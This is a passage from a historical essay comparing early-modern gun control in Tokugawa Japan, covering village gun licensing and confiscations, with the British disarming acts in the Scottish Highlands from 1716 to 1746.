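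Kaga, on the northern coast, went furthest. Ando (安藤, 2023) traces the process month by month in *加賀藩領における鉄砲改めと狩猟・鳥獣害*, a study of the domain's gun inspections. Before 1687 the lords of Kaga had been giving guns to villages. In 1650 one village headman received a gun with 3,000 balls to shoot deer, boar and birds. In 1656 the lord promised another headman five guns so that his son could learn to shoot, but delivered only one. After the shogunate's order arrived, Kaga's inspectors listed the guns in the spring of 1688 and let people keep them. In November they changed course, for reasons Ando could not establish, and asked which owners would suffer without their guns. By early 1689 the domain had apparently confiscated every gun it had not previously issued or approved, which left 109 guns in three provinces.

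Officials in at least one large domain did take most of the guns out of the villages, but they did so a century after Hideyoshi, when the shogun was trying to stop people killing animals.

Historians disagree about whether Tsunayoshi meant to disarm anyone. Tsukamoto Manabu, who first drew attention to village guns as farm tools, thought the survey amounted to a limited disarmament of the people. Nesaki Mitsuo replied that it was part of the compassion laws and was meant to prevent cruel killing. Takei Koichi, who studied the Kanto, thinks officials there seized guns as weapons before Tsunayoshi's rule because they feared bandits, but under Tsunayoshi managed them as tools for farming and hunting.

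A further order of 1689 supports Nesaki and Takei's interpretation. It allowed farmers to fire live rounds for a fixed number of days if boar or deer were ruining the crops or wolves were attacking people, but anyone who was not a hunter had to bury the dead animal on the spot and could not eat it or sell it. These restrictions would discourage killing for profit but would do nothing to protect a ruler from armed peasants. The confiscations in Matsumoto and Kaga disarmed many villagers, whatever Tsunayoshi intended.

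### Boar and paperwork

Once a domain had taken its farmers' guns, it had to deal with wild animals itself. Kaga sent foot soldiers, who carried out nineteen of the twenty wolf hunts recorded in one of its provinces between 1698 and 1700. Sendai also sent soldiers at first, but Murakami found that a man with a gun arrived about five days after the local deputy asked for one, presumably often too late to keep boar from eating the crops.

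Tsunayoshi died at the start of 1709, and within about three months the shogunate allowed farmers to load their guns with bullets. From 1717, the domains outside the Kanto no longer had to report to Edo about their village guns. In the 1720s, the shogunate encouraged villagers to borrow guns and use them all year round.

Kaga's farmers had few guns left. In the 1740s villages in the district of Tonami asked to borrow some, and the domain again sent soldiers after the boar, but the animals hid in the undergrowth. The boar no longer feared drums and bamboo horns, and farmers who sat up all night guarding the fields were too tired to work in them. In 1750 the district officials found a way around the ban. The old list gave a total of 110 approved guns, which was a clerk's addition error. Fire had destroyed two of the guns, and the headman of 1656 had never received four of his five. The officials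 argued that the domain could therefore issue up to six guns without exceeding the approved total, and the domain issued four.

In 1772 Kaga sent 35 more guns to the province of Noto, from stock it had confiscated more than eighty years earlier and evidently kept. By the first years of the nineteenth century Tonami alone had 121 guns, and people were buying and selling them without telling the authorities. The domain inspected guns again in 1835 to regain control of the trade.

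In Aizu, another northern domain, officials took 361 guns from the villages in 1688. In 1732 they took another 315 and let villagers keep 277 licensed hunting guns. Either the first inspectors had missed nearly half of the unlicensed guns, or villagers had bought or made almost as many over the next 44 years as they had lost.

Kaga had more success controlling powder. A matchlock lasts for generations, but every shot uses up powder, so its owner needs a steady supply. In 1774 the lord of Kaga agreed to supply powder for use against boar, on condition that military needs came first. In 1778 the domain refused a request for about 120 kilograms as excessive. From 1776 it also paid a bounty of about 18 litres of rice for each dead boar, to save powder. According to one contemporary storybook, farmers brought in thousands of tails within days.

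### Who looked after the guns

Under the licensing system, hunters owned their guns, but a farmer's gun nominally belonged to the domain or the shogunate, which lent it to him. Officials gave licence holders a small wooden tablet. Some farmers had a "two-season" gun, which they were supposed to hand back after the harvest. Others had a "four-season" gun, which they returned for a few days each year and then borrowed again. According to SamuraiWiki, most of these guns probably never left the house, and families passed them down as if on permanent loan.

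The domain kept the register, but the village did nearly all the work of managing the guns. Enomoto describes a man who asked to keep using his gun for another year. The other villagers judged him selfish, refused, and gave the gun to somebody they trusted. When nobody needed a gun any longer, villagers sealed it so it would not fire. They also had to tell the domain before repairing or replacing one, so that the register stayed accurate. They paid for the upkeep themselves. Howell cites a 1729 bill in which a gunsmith charged the village of Sanbagawa, in the hills north-west of Edo, more than 11 gold *ryo* for mending 35 guns.

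In Sendai each gun holder signed a pledge every year. He promised not to shoot for wages, not to hunt outside his own village without permission, and not to lend the gun, even to his father or son. The village headman and the other members of the holder's five-household group, neighbours who answered for each other's conduct, also signed. If the holder committed a crime with the gun, they were all guilty.

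Murakami doubts that anyone took the pledges very seriously. Some villagers used the same sheet of paper for years, changing only the date. In 1723 a sick farmer handed his gun to a servant and had the servant shoot birds with it. The authorities locked the farmer up for a few days and confined his relatives and neighbours to their homes. Another hunter, told to produce his gun for inspection, wrote to the headman that he had pawned it the previous winter. He asked the headman to settle the matter quietly and show the letter to nobody else, pointing out that the headman would not benefit if it became known.

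The headman could cover up for the hunter, but he and the other villagers knew who the hunter was, and probably whether he would rob travellers. Officials in the castle town knew far less. The domain made neighbours share the punishment for serious crimes, which gave them a reason to keep guns away from dangerous people. It didn't matter much if they also overlooked a pawned gun or a few dead birds.

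### The gunsmiths

The shogunate tried harder to control gunmakers. According to Galindo García, in 1607 it authorised only Nagahama, the district that included the gunsmiths' village of Kunitomo, to produce guns and powder. Smiths could not move to other provinces, share their methods or sell a gun without first telling Edo. The shogunate later paid them a stipend whether or not they made guns, so they did not need to look for customers elsewhere.

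The monopoly was aimed mainly at the daimyo, since a lord who could buy guns freely could fight the shogun, but it was incomplete. The port city of Sakai, near Osaka, kept making guns in large numbers, including 3,883 in 1653. According to MLIT's *Gun Manufacturing Around Japan*, the lord of Sendai secretly sent craftsmen to Kunitomo to learn the trade and then set up his own gun works, which operated until the nineteenth century.

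Sakai's gunsmiths had their best years half a century after the restrictions began. Galindo García connects this with the licences, which gave villagers a lawful reason to order guns. Output fell steeply after Tsunayoshi's survey, to no more than about 500 guns a year by around 1700. This fall is weak evidence that the Japanese were giving up guns, because local smiths had taken over much of the village trade by the eighteenth century, Sakai's gunsmiths could not legally accept private orders again until 1746, and farmers were still using old guns.

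### Why they rarely shot at each other

The ordinance of 1610, which threatened whole villages with death if they took weapons to a quarrel over land or water, seems to have had some effect. Enomoto cites records of villages that had hundreds of weapons but held back from fighting their neighbours because they feared the government's response. The authorities were almost certain to find out about a battle between villages, even though a farmer might hide a gun for years.

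The threat of punishment worked less well on individuals. In the later seventeenth century, an Edo magistrate's office recorded 300 deaths and injuries, about 250 of them apparently from blades. It noted the type of blade in roughly 100 cases. In 70 of those, the attacker had used a short sword, which townspeople could lawfully wear, even though attackers faced penalties as severe as death. SamuraiWiki reports no case of anyone shooting another person in a street brawl. A man in a rage could draw a short sword immediately, but a matchlock was usually at home in a village, and its owner had to load it and light the fuse.

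Villagers and lords also rarely shot at each other. Peasants often protested, usually over taxes, and sometimes brought guns, but they fired them to signal to one another. In the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate generally forbade lords to use guns against protesters unless the protesters had used guns first. Historians such as Fujiki and Takei infer an informal agreement between the two sides. Protesters were bargaining with their lord, and few wanted to overthrow him. A lord who opened fire would lose his standing with the villagers, on whose taxes he lived. He might also turn a riot that he could keep quiet into a small war that the shogunate would hear about and might punish him for, as it had punished Terazawa.

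This agreement is hard to distinguish from plain fear. Villagers knew what the army had done at Shimabara, so protesting unarmed was sensible even if they despised their lord. The rule that lords could shoot only at protesters who had used guns also gave villagers a strong reason not to use theirs. But fear of peasants with matchlocks doesn't fully explain why the lords held back, since they could have won most of these fights.

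Some protesters were still following the custom at the end of the period. In 1866 thousands of poor villagers in the hills west of Edo attacked the houses of the rich in the Bushu rising. Kawamoto's study of the weapons that rebels in this area carried, *携行武器から見た秩父事件* (2003), quotes the villagers' instructions to bring sickles, saws and axes and to leave swords and spears at home, which they obeyed. In 1884, after the shogunate and its customs had gone, rebels in the same region told people to turn out with guns, swords and bamboo spears or have their houses burned.

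### Guns become weapons again

Howell argues that for most of the period villagers and officials thought of village guns as farm implements, and that this changed from the 1840s because of a fear of strangers. As the rural economy became more commercial, more people lost their land, and some joined masterless samurai and other drifters in gangs that extorted money and food from villages. From 1805 the shogunate repeatedly banned peasants from practising martial arts, including shooting.

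In the late 1830s the shogunate sent inspectors to look for "hidden guns". They found them in 498 villages in the Kanto, most of them in the mountains. Most owners kept these guns in plain sight and used them in the normal way, but had not kept up with the paperwork. The officials promised not to punish people who registered, though they confiscated many guns. In Sanbagawa the villagers counted 94 guns a week before the inspectors arrived, then counted again and found six more. Takei concludes that the shogunate worried about outlaws getting guns and had little fear of a peasant revolt. Afterwards it tried to keep order by controlling the trade in gunpowder.

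Villagers were afraid of the gangs too. They set traps, organised patrols and drove gangs out with their hunting guns, and local authorities often rewarded them. By the 1860s villages were asking for military training. In 1864, when samurai rebels from the domain of Mito marched through the region, Sanbagawa promised to send two hunters and twelve holders of four-season guns to help stop them. Hiroshima, a domain in western Japan, had restricted village guns for most of the period. It now encouraged peasants to buy them and allowed a market to grow, because it wanted help against pirates and disorder.

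The authorities also used peasant gun squads against the Bushu rising of 1866. The rioters had left even their swords at home, so only the government's side brought guns. By then the register listed men who owned guns and could shoot, so the authorities knew where to find recruits.

This history suggests that villagers had not forgotten that their guns could kill people. They had not needed them for that purpose while the domains kept order. Once the domains could no longer do so, a farmer with a reason to use his scaring gun as a weapon again only had to load it with a ball.

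### What Perrin's defenders can still say

Perrin was wrong about who had guns, but he had a better case about what kind of guns they were. Matchlocks remained the standard firearm in Japan for more than three centuries, according to MLIT, while Western gunsmiths moved on to newer designs. Japanese officials had known about the flintlock, which needs no burning fuse, since 1643, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721, but it never caught on. Some villages were probably still using matchlocks from Hideyoshi's wars two hundred years later.

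In *Displaying Authority*, Lauro (2012) rejects Perrin's "reversion to the sword" but agrees that gun production and military technology declined. Lauro attributes the decline to the lack of war, the shogunate's restrictions and Japan's limited contact with foreigners. These causes are hard to separate. The shogunate discouraged smiths from experimenting, but there was also little reason to pay for experiments in peacetime, and farmers did not need better guns to scare off monkeys. According to SamuraiWiki, shooters may also have preferred the matchlock because it had less recoil.

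Perrin also thought that samurai disliked guns because a gun let a peasant kill a trained swordsman. The blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, defends a weaker version, that this prejudice helped make gun control possible but did not drive the policy. However, warriors do not seem to have been very prejudiced against guns. They founded schools of marksmanship and wrote secret scrolls on the subject. Ieyasu had a reputation as a superb shot, and the shogun Hidetada made a ritual gun salute part of the New Year ceremonies in 1620. Lauro describes a painted screen of the shogun's heir visiting a shrine in 1642, in which onlookers bow to the ground before a procession that includes ten matchlocks in scarlet leather covers.

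The more defensible claim is that the shogunate slowed an arms race among the lords. This served it well for two centuries, but less well once Western warships began to appear off the coast. The shogunate could not afford to rearm the country by itself, so it had to let the domains buy modern weapons. Two of those domains, Satsuma and Choshu, then led its overthrow.

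## The Highland disarming acts of 1716 and 1725

Tokugawa officials could leave guns in the villages because headmen and neighbours watched the owners. The British government had nobody to do this in most of the Scottish Highlands. Clan chiefs held local authority there, and several had just led their people against the king.

A Highland chief's kinsmen and tenants followed him in war. Some held their land on condition that they join his armed following or guard his property, and others went out of loyalty or for fear of eviction. To summon them, he sent a man round with the fiery cross, a burnt stick carried with a note of where to meet. Since 1689 some chiefs had used these private armies to support the Jacobites, who wanted to restore the Catholic James VII of Scotland and II of England, or his heirs, to the throne he had lost in the revolution of 1688. In 1715, a year after George I came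 from Hanover to take the crown, the Jacobites rose for James's son. The rising failed within months, and in 1716 Parliament set out to disarm the Highlands.

### What Parliament ordered in 1716

Random Scottish History's *George I., 1st Year, Chapter 54, 1715* (2019) reproduces the Act in full. From 1 November 1716, ordinary people in fifteen shires could no longer "have in his or their Custody, use or bear" a broadsword, a target (a small shield), a poignard, whinger or dirk (short blades), a side pistol, a gun or any other warlike weapon. The area ran from the rivers Forth and Leven to Caithness, at the northern tip of the mainland, and included much low-lying farmland on the east coast.

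The main clause is badly drafted. It forbids people to have the weapons in their custody, but then adds "in the Fields, or in the Way" to church, market, burials and other gatherings, which seems to exempt weapons kept at home. But other clauses suggest that Parliament meant to ban possession. They let certain people keep a fixed number of weapons, which would be pointless if everyone could keep them at home, and they require others to lay theirs aside.

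Anyone convicted of a first offence lost the weapon, paid a fine of between £5 and £40 and spent a month in prison. The fine doubled with each further offence. Offenders who could not pay could be shipped to the colonies for seven years. Half the fine went to the informer. Court clerks had to send a copy of every conviction to a central register, so that judges would recognise repeat offenders.

Peers and their sons were exempt. A commoner who could vote in parliamentary elections, or who had an income of £400 Scots a year, could keep two guns, two pairs of pistols and two swords. That income was about £33 sterling, so the heaviest fine for a first offence was more than some of these men received in a year. Chartered towns could keep up to 200 weapons for their guards, but had to store them in a magazine, not in private houses.

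Parliament also offered to pay for weapons, but only if the owner had stayed faithful to the king during the rising. The lord lieutenant of each county, the king's chief representative there, was to announce when and where to hand them in and appoint at least five people to value them on oath. The owner took a receipt to the local tax collector, who had to pay it out of the first public money that came in.

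The Act also dealt with the chiefs' right to call up men. From August 1717 tenants were to pay money instead of providing the services of "Hosting, Hunting, Watching, and Warding", and any new contract for such services was void. This was a sensible reform, but many clansmen followed their chief for reasons other than a contract.

### Broken guns from Holland

In July 1724 George I sent Major-General George Wade to find out how well the Act had worked. That December, Wade told the king in *General Wade's Report on the Highlands* that the most hostile clans were "better Armed than ever".

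Wade reported that the valuers priced surrendered weapons far above their real worth because they knew the government would bear the cost. He said hardly anyone handed in a weapon that still worked. He had also heard that, between the passing of the Act and its enforcement, people had brought in large quantities of broken arms from Holland and sold them to the state at exorbitant prices. The National Library of Scotland's version of the report adds "and other foreign countries".

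Wade heard about the imports from informants, and he gave no figures for the weapons or the money. But the scheme did give people a reason to import broken weapons. Suppose a working musket is worth 20 shillings to its owner, a broken one costs 2 shillings in Holland, and the valuers pay 15 shillings for either. The owner keeps the working musket, and the importer makes 13 shillings before freight on each broken one. If the valuers raise the price to 25 shillings, some working muskets will come in, but the importer's profit rises to 23 shillings before freight. A higher price helps only if the valuers pay much less for a gun that won't fire.

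The valuers had little reason to be so strict, since a generous price pleased their neighbours and cost them nothing. Parliament had set no penalty for valuing a ruined gun as a good one, though it had set one of £100 for refusing to act as a valuer.

The main problem, which even an honest valuation would not have fixed, was that the Act paid nothing to a Jacobite who gave up a sword. To be paid, he had to pass as loyal or find a loyal neighbour to hand it in. The government was therefore offering to buy weapons from the people it had least reason to disarm, while relying on fines to disarm the rest.

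The fines did not work either. Wade wrote that officials had never levied one, and never could, because the Highlanders were too poor. Transportation was the penalty for people who could not pay, but it required a conviction, and Wade found only one acting justice of the peace in an area more than a hundred miles around. He believed three of the deputy sheriffs had fought for the Jacobites in 1715.

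Informers risked being killed as well as going unpaid. The Camerons had sworn on a drawn dagger never to take money for revealing who had stolen cattle, and other clans had copied them. In December 1723 a Cameron suspected of breaking the oath was called out of his hut at night and hanged near his door. The oath also covered informing on a clansman for anything else, so a man who knew about a hidden musket would have had reason to hesitate before reporting it, especially when his reward was half of a fine that nobody could collect. In terms of the owner's choice described earlier, *F* was large under the Act, but *p* was close to zero.

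### The clans that obeyed

The king had also asked Wade to investigate a complaint from loyal Highlanders that they had obeyed the Act and were now defenceless. Like the seven obedient households in the hamlet, they had given up their weapons while neighbours kept theirs, and those neighbours were also stealing their cattle.

The fullest surviving statement of this complaint comes from 1745, when another Jacobite army was already in the field. The National Archives' *Disarming Act* transcribes a letter of 16 September in which the senior Scottish judge Fletcher told the Marquess of Tweeddale, the minister responsible for Scotland, that the first Act had worked "quite contrary" to what Parliament intended. He said the disaffected clans had hidden their arms at the time or acquired new ones since, while the loyal clans had "truely submitted" and still had few or no firearms.

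Fletcher wanted legal authority to arm the loyal clans, so he had a reason to make them sound helpless. In his report, Wade estimated the arms in hostile hands and excluded those that the loyal clans had, "provided as they alledge, for their own defence". Some loyal clans had therefore either kept weapons or bought more by 1724. The complaint was probably true of many families but exaggerated for the clans as a whole.

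A list from Tiree, an island in the Inner Hebrides that belonged to the Campbell dukes of Argyll, records what weapons each man handed in and whether he had rebelled, stayed at home or served in the government's militia. It dates from after the rising of 1715, but may record a local collection made before the Act came into force. Clelland (2001) reprints it house by house in *Tiree*, a history of the island.

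About 340 households gave up 46 guns, 67 swords, 11 pistols, 11 targets and 36 dirks. That is roughly one gun for every seven households and three blades (swords and dirks) for every ten, compared with nearly one blade per household in the Kaga county that Hideyoshi's officials disarmed. Most entries read "has no arms". Some of these men were surely telling the truth, since Tiree was poor, but the list does not show whether anyone searched their houses.

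The Tiree entries partly support the loyal clans' complaint. Of the 46 guns, 18 came from people the clerk had marked as not having rebelled. Mr John Ross, who lived at Grianall with two servants, handed in three of them along with some spare parts. But loyal Campbells, who were friends of the landlord, seem to have kept their weapons. The duke's bailiff, Colin Campbell, had served in the militia and is listed with three guns, two swords, a target and a pistol "of his own". Archibald Campbell at Gott is listed with three guns, three swords and three targets. The clerk did not record either man as handing anything in, and left their weapons out of the totals.

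The rebels' own officers had taken many of their guns before the clerk arrived. About twenty entries mention a gun that had gone to "Kernburg", probably Cairnburgh, an island castle off Mull. Several lairds, listed by the names of their estates (Tarbert, Torloisk, Brolas), had collected the guns as the men came home. Many of these men then gave the clerk a sword, the only weapon they had left. A government count of the weapons surrendered on Tiree would have shown a respectable number of swords but left out some of the best weapons, which were in a castle controlled by the people most likely to use them again.

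Other owners no longer had their weapons. One man had sold his sword in the north, another had lost his axe in Perth, and a third had not rebelled but had given his gun to a neighbour who did. Even an honest clerk would have struggled to work out how many weapons were left on the island.

### The Spanish arms of 1719

The remaining stock of weapons also grew after the Act. In 1719 Spain, then at war with Britain, landed a small force near Eilean Donan castle on the west coast to support another Jacobite rising. Government troops defeated the rebels at Glenshiel, but the Spaniards had given the clans a large number of weapons.

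Wade saw many of these weapons five years later while travelling through the area, and recognised them by their unusual make and the shape of their locks. He thought the hostile clans had 5,000 or 6,000 arms, including the Spanish ones, and about 12,000 men able to fight, so they would have had roughly one weapon for every two men.

Wade called this a moderate estimate but did not explain how he reached it. He was also about to ask for troops, money and a new law, so a large number suited him. Still, his evidence for the Spanish arms is better than his evidence for the Dutch ones, because he had seen the Spanish arms himself. The £5 fine clearly did not deter people who still carried foreign muskets openly enough for a visiting general to inspect the locks.

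### A summons for each clan

In April 1725 Wade gave the king a plan. He wrote that the first Act had only defrauded the public and made the government's enemies more formidable. He wanted to summon the clans one after another, with an army camped nearby, and make anyone who kept weapons serve as a soldier overseas. Within weeks, Parliament passed most of this plan in the Act that Random Scottish History's *George I., 11th Year, Chapter [26], 1724* (2019) reproduces.

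The new procedure began with a letter of summons, a public order for a named clan or everyone living within stated boundaries to bring their arms to a certain place on a certain day. Officials did not need a list of owners. They had to fix one copy of the summons to the door of each parish church on a Sunday, between ten in the morning and two in the afternoon, at least four days before the surrender, and another to the market cross of the county town at least eight days before. If people stopped the messenger from reaching the church, the copy on the market cross was enough. The messengers then swore to what they had done, and a clerk recorded their oaths in a book so that nobody could later claim not to have been told.

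Parliament also offered an amnesty. Once the summons was posted, the authorities could not prosecute people in the area for having had weapons before the appointed day. Without the amnesty, a man who handed in a musket would have been admitting that he had broken the first Act for nine years.

After that day, two justices could convict a man on the testimony of two witnesses, and the penalty was service in the army overseas. The justices held him without bail and handed him to an officer, who had the articles of war read to the man. From then on he was a soldier, and the army could treat him as a deserter if he ran away. This penalty could be imposed on people who had no money to pay a fine.

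Parliament also made it easier to prosecute people for hiding weapons. If searchers found arms in a house, barn or outbuilding, the court was to treat the householder as the owner unless they could show otherwise. A woman convicted in this way faced two years in prison and a fine of up to £100. Searchers could enter by day, or at night with a constable. Soldiers could break up any group of five or more people who obstructed them, and the law protected the soldiers if they killed someone who resisted.

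The second Act did not provide for paying owners, and their weapons went to the king to dispose of as he liked. Wade's plan did set aside money for "Gratuitys" to Highlanders who helped with the disarming or revealed hidden arms. This rewarded people for reporting weapons rather than for giving them up, which removed the market for Dutch scrap weapons. It is unclear whether many Highlanders dared to take the money, given what had happened to the Cameron in 1723.

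The Act still had a serious weakness. Wade did not trust local men to impose the penalties and had asked for power to let outsiders do it. The king could now choose anyone to issue a summons or order a search, but a conviction still needed two justices of the peace, and Wade had trouble finding even one in the region. The disarming powers also lasted only seven years and then until the end of the next session of Parliament, so they ran out in the early 1730s.

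### Brahan Castle and Fort William

Wade planned to start with the Mackenzies and the other tenants of the Earl of Seaforth, who had lost his lands for joining the rising of 1715 and was living in France. This was a bold choice, since the tenants still paid their rents to the earl's servant, Donald Murchison, who sent the money abroad. In 1721 Murchison had led more than 400 armed men against the government's rent collector and his escort of thirty soldiers, and forced the collector to sign over his powers.

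Wade planned to camp at Brahan Castle, the earl's main house, and summon the tenants there. He would have four battalions, fifty dragoons and about 300 Highland troops, and a warship would wait off the east coast to take away anyone condemned to serve overseas. He also suggested promising the tenants that they would not have to pay again the rents they had already given Murchison. They were more than a year behind in paying the earl, so this promise was probably worth a good deal to them. If they still refused, he meant to punish them as a warning to others.

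Disarming the strongest hostile clan first also meant that those who obeyed no longer had to give up their weapons before their dangerous neighbours did, as they had under the Act of 1716.

Mackenzie's *General George Wade and His Roads*, a paper read at Inverness in 1897, traces Wade's movements from his order book. The government issued the warrant for disarming on 1 June 1725, and Wade reached Edinburgh on the 16th. On 31 August, about eleven weeks after he arrived, he reported that the Mackenzies and other tenants of Seaforth had handed over their arms. The report is held in the National Archives. It seems nobody had to fight.

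Wade then used the Mackenzies' surrender to put pressure on the Camerons. High Life Highland, which looks after the Lochiel family's papers, describes a letter in which he called on John Cameron of Lochiel and his clan to hand in their weapons at Fort William, as the Mackenzies had already done at Brahan. Hideyoshi had made the same argument to his northern provinces, but Wade's claim was easier to believe because the Camerons could check it with the Mackenzies.

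The Mackenzies could have given up their worst weapons and buried the rest. Wade had considered this and was not much worried. He wrote in his plan that it would be enough to take the Highlanders' weapons or force the clans to hide them underground, "where they will rust and spoil". Either way, he expected cattle raids to stop and rebellion to become very difficult.

By this standard, Wade thought he had succeeded. In letters quoted in Robert Chambers's *Domestic Annals of Scotland*, he told a minister in London in August 1726 that the Act had "fully answered all that was proposed by it" and that nobody carried arms in the Highlands except those with a legal right to. This is better evidence that the ban on carrying arms worked than that the ban on possessing them did.

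A later search is also weak evidence that the Highlands had been disarmed. In November 1728 Simon Fraser, Lord Lovat, took sixty men through the north-west, captured twenty-six thieves in a week and reported that he had found no arms because almost all of them had already been collected. But Lovat commanded one of the government's Highland companies and wanted to look useful. Chambers found that he paid newspapers to print flattering reports about himself.

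### Companies, forts and roads

The Highland companies were central to Wade's plan because the people he had disarmed needed protection. Regular soldiers did not know the mountain paths, could not stand the rain, and had done little to stop cattle raids. Under William III the government had raised companies of Highlanders, who knew the country and spoke Gaelic, but some of their commanders took bribes to let thieves go and drew pay for twice as many men as they had.

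Wade proposed six new companies, totalling about 300 men, subject to military law and supervised by the garrison commanders. They were to disarm the clans, stop raids and arrest outlaws. The companies also rearmed clans that the government trusted, as Machiavelli would have advised. By 1726 Wade reported that they had effectively stopped the raids. If so, they protected a disarmed farmer's cattle better than a musket would have, because he could not guard them on an open hillside every night.

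Wade also wanted forts strong enough to hold a battalion at Inverness and at Killihnimen, later Fort Augustus, at the south-western end of Loch Ness. He thought the garrisons could gather 1,000 men at Killihnimen within twenty-four hours. A boat would carry soldiers and supplies along the loch. The government already had four barracks in the Highlands, but Wade considered two of them badly placed, and some held only thirty men.

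People now remember Wade for his roads, which began almost as an afterthought. None of the eleven proposals in his 1724 report mentions building them, and the plan of April 1725 includes only money for "mending the Roads between the Garrisons". Mackenzie shows that soldiers were at work between Killihnimen and Fort William by that autumn. Wade had expected extra costs of up to £10,000 a year, but he told the king he had spent no more than £2,000 in the first year.

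Soldiers dug Wade's roads for an extra sixpence a day. In September 1727 Wade drove to Fort William in a coach and six horses, astonishing people who had never seen such a thing, and the following summer he had 300 men working on the road between Dunkeld and Inverness. By 1738 he had built 250 miles of roads and bridges, according to Auer in *Clans in the Highlands, 1724*. The roads let the army reach a rebellious clan before it could gather its allies, but the Jacobites also used them to march south in 1745.

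### What the rising of 1745 revealed

Charles Edward Stuart, grandson of the deposed James VII, sailed from France and landed on the west coast of Scotland in the summer of 1745. Within weeks, several clans had joined him, armed. The powers Parliament gave Wade had lapsed more than ten years earlier. The 1716 Act was still in force, but it had never deterred people who meant to rebel.

Fletcher, writing six weeks into the rising, thought that the hostile clans had either hidden their arms during the disarming or acquired others afterwards. He did not know how many had come from each source, and the proportion matters for judging Wade. If the clans had dug up old muskets, Wade had been too confident that hidden arms would rust. If they had bought or received new ones, the surrenders he took may have been real, but the government had failed to stop the clans rearming. Probably both had happened.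 Swords kept dry would have lasted the twenty years, though guns buried in wet ground would probably have rusted.

Wade had considered foreign arms shipments in 1725, and meant to put troops in the east coast ports to help the customs officers. He argued that if a foreign power landed weapons anyway, it could hardly distribute them among scattered Highlanders while garrisons held the middle of the country. But the Spaniards had landed theirs on the west coast, which was much harder to watch, and Charles landed there too. A chief who had already gathered his men could also take them to the weapons instead of distributing the weapons across the Highlands.

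Disarmament may have had some effect despite the rising. In 1724 Wade had listed clans with 11,140 fighting men as still disaffected. Four of the largest groups on his list, the Mackenzies, the Macleods, the Duke of Gordon's people and the Macdonalds of Sleat in Skye, had 6,000 of those men, and Fletcher now counted their chiefs as obedient to the government. The four clans he named as rebels, the Camerons and the Macdonalds of Clanranald, Keppoch and Glengarry, had about 2,600 by Wade's figures.

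The Mackenzies were disarmed at Brahan Castle, but their chiefs had also changed sides, so the disarming may not be why the clan stayed quiet. A chief who did not want to fight would keep his men at home whether or not they had muskets. Fletcher was also writing too early to know how everyone would behave. Lord Lewis Gordon, the duke's brother, joined the Jacobites, and so did Lovat's Frasers, whom Wade had counted as loyal.

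The loyal clans now had a legal problem as well as a shortage of guns. Under the Act of 1716 they could take up arms only if the king called them out, and they had to return any weapons they received from his magazines within twenty days of the end of their service. The ministers who could arrange this were in London, several days' ride from Fletcher in Edinburgh. He wrote on 16 September to ask for the authority, and the Jacobites entered Edinburgh the next day.

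## The Highlands after Culloden, 1746 to 1782

The Jacobites marched into England, turned back at Derby in December 1745 and retreated to the Highlands. On 16 April 1746 the Duke of Cumberland, George II's son, destroyed their army at Culloden, near Inverness. By then some of its men had handed in their weapons and gone home.

### Mercy for the common people

Wade had made the first offer of mercy on 30 October 1745. From his camp at Newcastle, he promised to pardon any man whose chief had threatened him into joining the rebels, provided the man surrendered his arms before 12 November. The results disappointed the government, perhaps because the Jacobites were still winning.

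Cumberland tried again on 24 February 1746, while the Jacobite army was retreating. He had a proclamation read morning and night in every parish church in Scotland. "Ordinary common" people who brought in their arms could expect the king's mercy, and he would pursue everyone else as traitors. *Culling the Herd* (Layne, 2021) cites army clerks' estimate that 4,500 people had surrendered their arms to ministers and justices of the peace by the end of April. That would be about a third of all the men who served in the Jacobite army.

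The clerks' estimate may be too high. According to Layne, the surviving local lists of people who surrendered support a figure of only "many hundreds". The estimate also covers the two weeks after Culloden, so it is impossible to tell how many people surrendered because of the promise of mercy and how many because of the defeat.

Some ministers turned away people who came to surrender. Patrick Stewart of Innervaik swore that he had tried to hand his gun to the minister at Blair Atholl, who refused it because of a rumour that Stewart was an officer. Because the government wanted to punish officers, Stewart kept a gun he was trying to give up. The government could not have punished everybody, since it already had more than 3,500 prisoners and nowhere to put them. Most of the common people who surrendered never went to prison.

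### Glenmoriston

A group of men from Glenmoriston and Glen Urquhart, beside Loch Ness, fared much worse after surrendering to Ludovick Grant, their chief, who supported the government. Mackay reports in *Urquhart and Glenmoriston*, his history of the two valleys, that the government shipped them to Barbados without trial. Only 18 were alive three years after they sailed. Mackay also found that a list of the Urquhart men described several as honest and forced into the rising. According to the Inverness Courier, Grant had told Cumberland that the men had surrendered without terms and that Cumberland could do as he liked with them.

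The army also punished people who had stayed at home. Lord Loudoun's militia from Skye came through Glenmoriston with him, smashed the ploughs and the stones used to grind corn, and drove off the cattle. Regular soldiers followed and shot one man as he waded a stream holding a written "protection" from a minister loyal to the government.

Much of Mackay's evidence comes from statements that Bishop Robert Forbes collected soon afterwards from Jacobites, who had good reason to hate the army. But Cumberland's own orders support part of their story. On 8 July he forbade anyone in the army to sell meal to Highlanders, on pain of a severe whipping. That month there were 8,000 captured cattle at Fort Augustus. Baptisms in the parish fell from 30 in 1745 to 12 in 1747.

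Seven men of Glenmoriston had seen what happened to their neighbours, and swore never to surrender themselves or their arms. They lived in a cave and ambushed soldiers, and they especially targeted Highlanders who worked for the army as guides and informers. They sheltered Charles Edward Stuart for about three weeks that summer, and nobody claimed the £30,000 reward for his capture.

The simple inequality for an owner's choice assumed that surrender cost the owner only the weapon. If the owner also expects to be punished for coming forward, at an expected cost of *S*, surrender makes sense only when

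*p* × *F* > *V* + *S*

A farmer whose gun is worth 10 faces a penalty of 60 if he is caught keeping it, with a one in five chance of discovery. The expected penalty is 12, so he gives the gun up. If he thinks there is also a one in ten chance that the soldiers will inflict the same penalty after he surrenders it, *S*, the expected penalty after surrender, is 6. Giving up the gun would then lose him 16, so he keeps it. Cumberland's promise lowered *S* for common people all over Scotland, and the voyage to Barbados raised it again for anyone who heard about it.

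### The Act of 1746

In July 1746 a London newspaper printed a letter from an army officer who thought it impossible to disarm "these Savages in their inaccessible Mountains". Parliament was then passing a bill to disarm the Highlanders, which became law on 12 August. Eagles quotes the letter and traces the bill in *A Farewell to Arms, Kilts and Sporrans*.

The 1746 Act, reproduced in Scottish History's *Act of Proscription 1746*, copied much of the 1725 Act, which had expired. The lord lieutenant of a county, or anyone the king chose, could again send a letter of summons to named people or to everyone in an area. The new Act also kept the amnesty for people who obeyed, the rules for posting copies, and the power to search houses by day or night. Parliament mainly changed the penalties and the courts, and added a ban on Highland dress.

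| Offence | First conviction | Second conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Having or bearing arms after the day in the summons | £15 fine, and prison until paid | Transportation for seven years |
| Hiding arms, or helping to hide them | Fine of £15 to £100, and prison until paid | Transportation for seven years |
| Wearing Highland dress | Six months in prison, without bail | Transportation for seven years |

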